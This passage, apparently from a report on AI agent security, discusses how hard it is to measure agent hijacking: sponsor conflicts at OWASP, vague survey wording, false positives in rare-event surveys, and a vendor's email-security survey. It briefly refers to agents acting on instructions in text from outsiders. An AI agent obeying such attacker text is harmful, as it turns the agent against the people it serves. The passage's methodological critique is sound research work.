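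The project also has commercial sponsors. OWASP's September announcement (2026) welcomed four new ones, including F5 and WitnessAI, and carried comments from companies that sell protection for agents. People who sell defenses often know a good deal about attacks, but they also have a reason to rank highly the risks their products address. None of this shows that sponsors influenced the vote.

Researchers can survey companies about actual events, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. A yes to "Has your organisation had an AI security incident?" could refer to a stolen payment, a blocked email, an employee who pasted a contract into a chatbot, or a wrong answer. It would be better to ask whether an agent had taken an action because of text from an outsider, what the action was and how the company found out. A respondent who can't say how the company found out may be guessing.

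Rare events are especially hard to measure with surveys. Suppose 501 people answer and 1% of them, about 5 people, have seen an agent hijacked. If 3% of the others say yes by mistake, perhaps because they are thinking of an ordinary phishing email, that adds about 15. The survey result would be 4%, and three quarters of the yes answers would be wrong. A survey could also undercount attacks if many companies had suffered them without noticing.

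IRONSCALES, which sells email security, surveyed 501 professionals in October 2026. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 percentage points. That margin doesn't account for mistaken answers, a vague question or a sample drawn from people already interested in email security. The company benefits when readers worry about hostile email, so its survey is better treated as vendor evidence of what those professionals believe than as a measure of how often agents follow attackers' instructions.

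Official research has so far been more useful for showing how companies use agents. The consultation for the Australian government found in mid-2026 that few companies had deliberately connected several agents. This helps interpret the incident counts, since there can't be many recorded attacks on systems that few companies run. If more companies connect their agents and incidents rise, researchers will need to know how many such systems there are to tell whether each one has become more dangerous.
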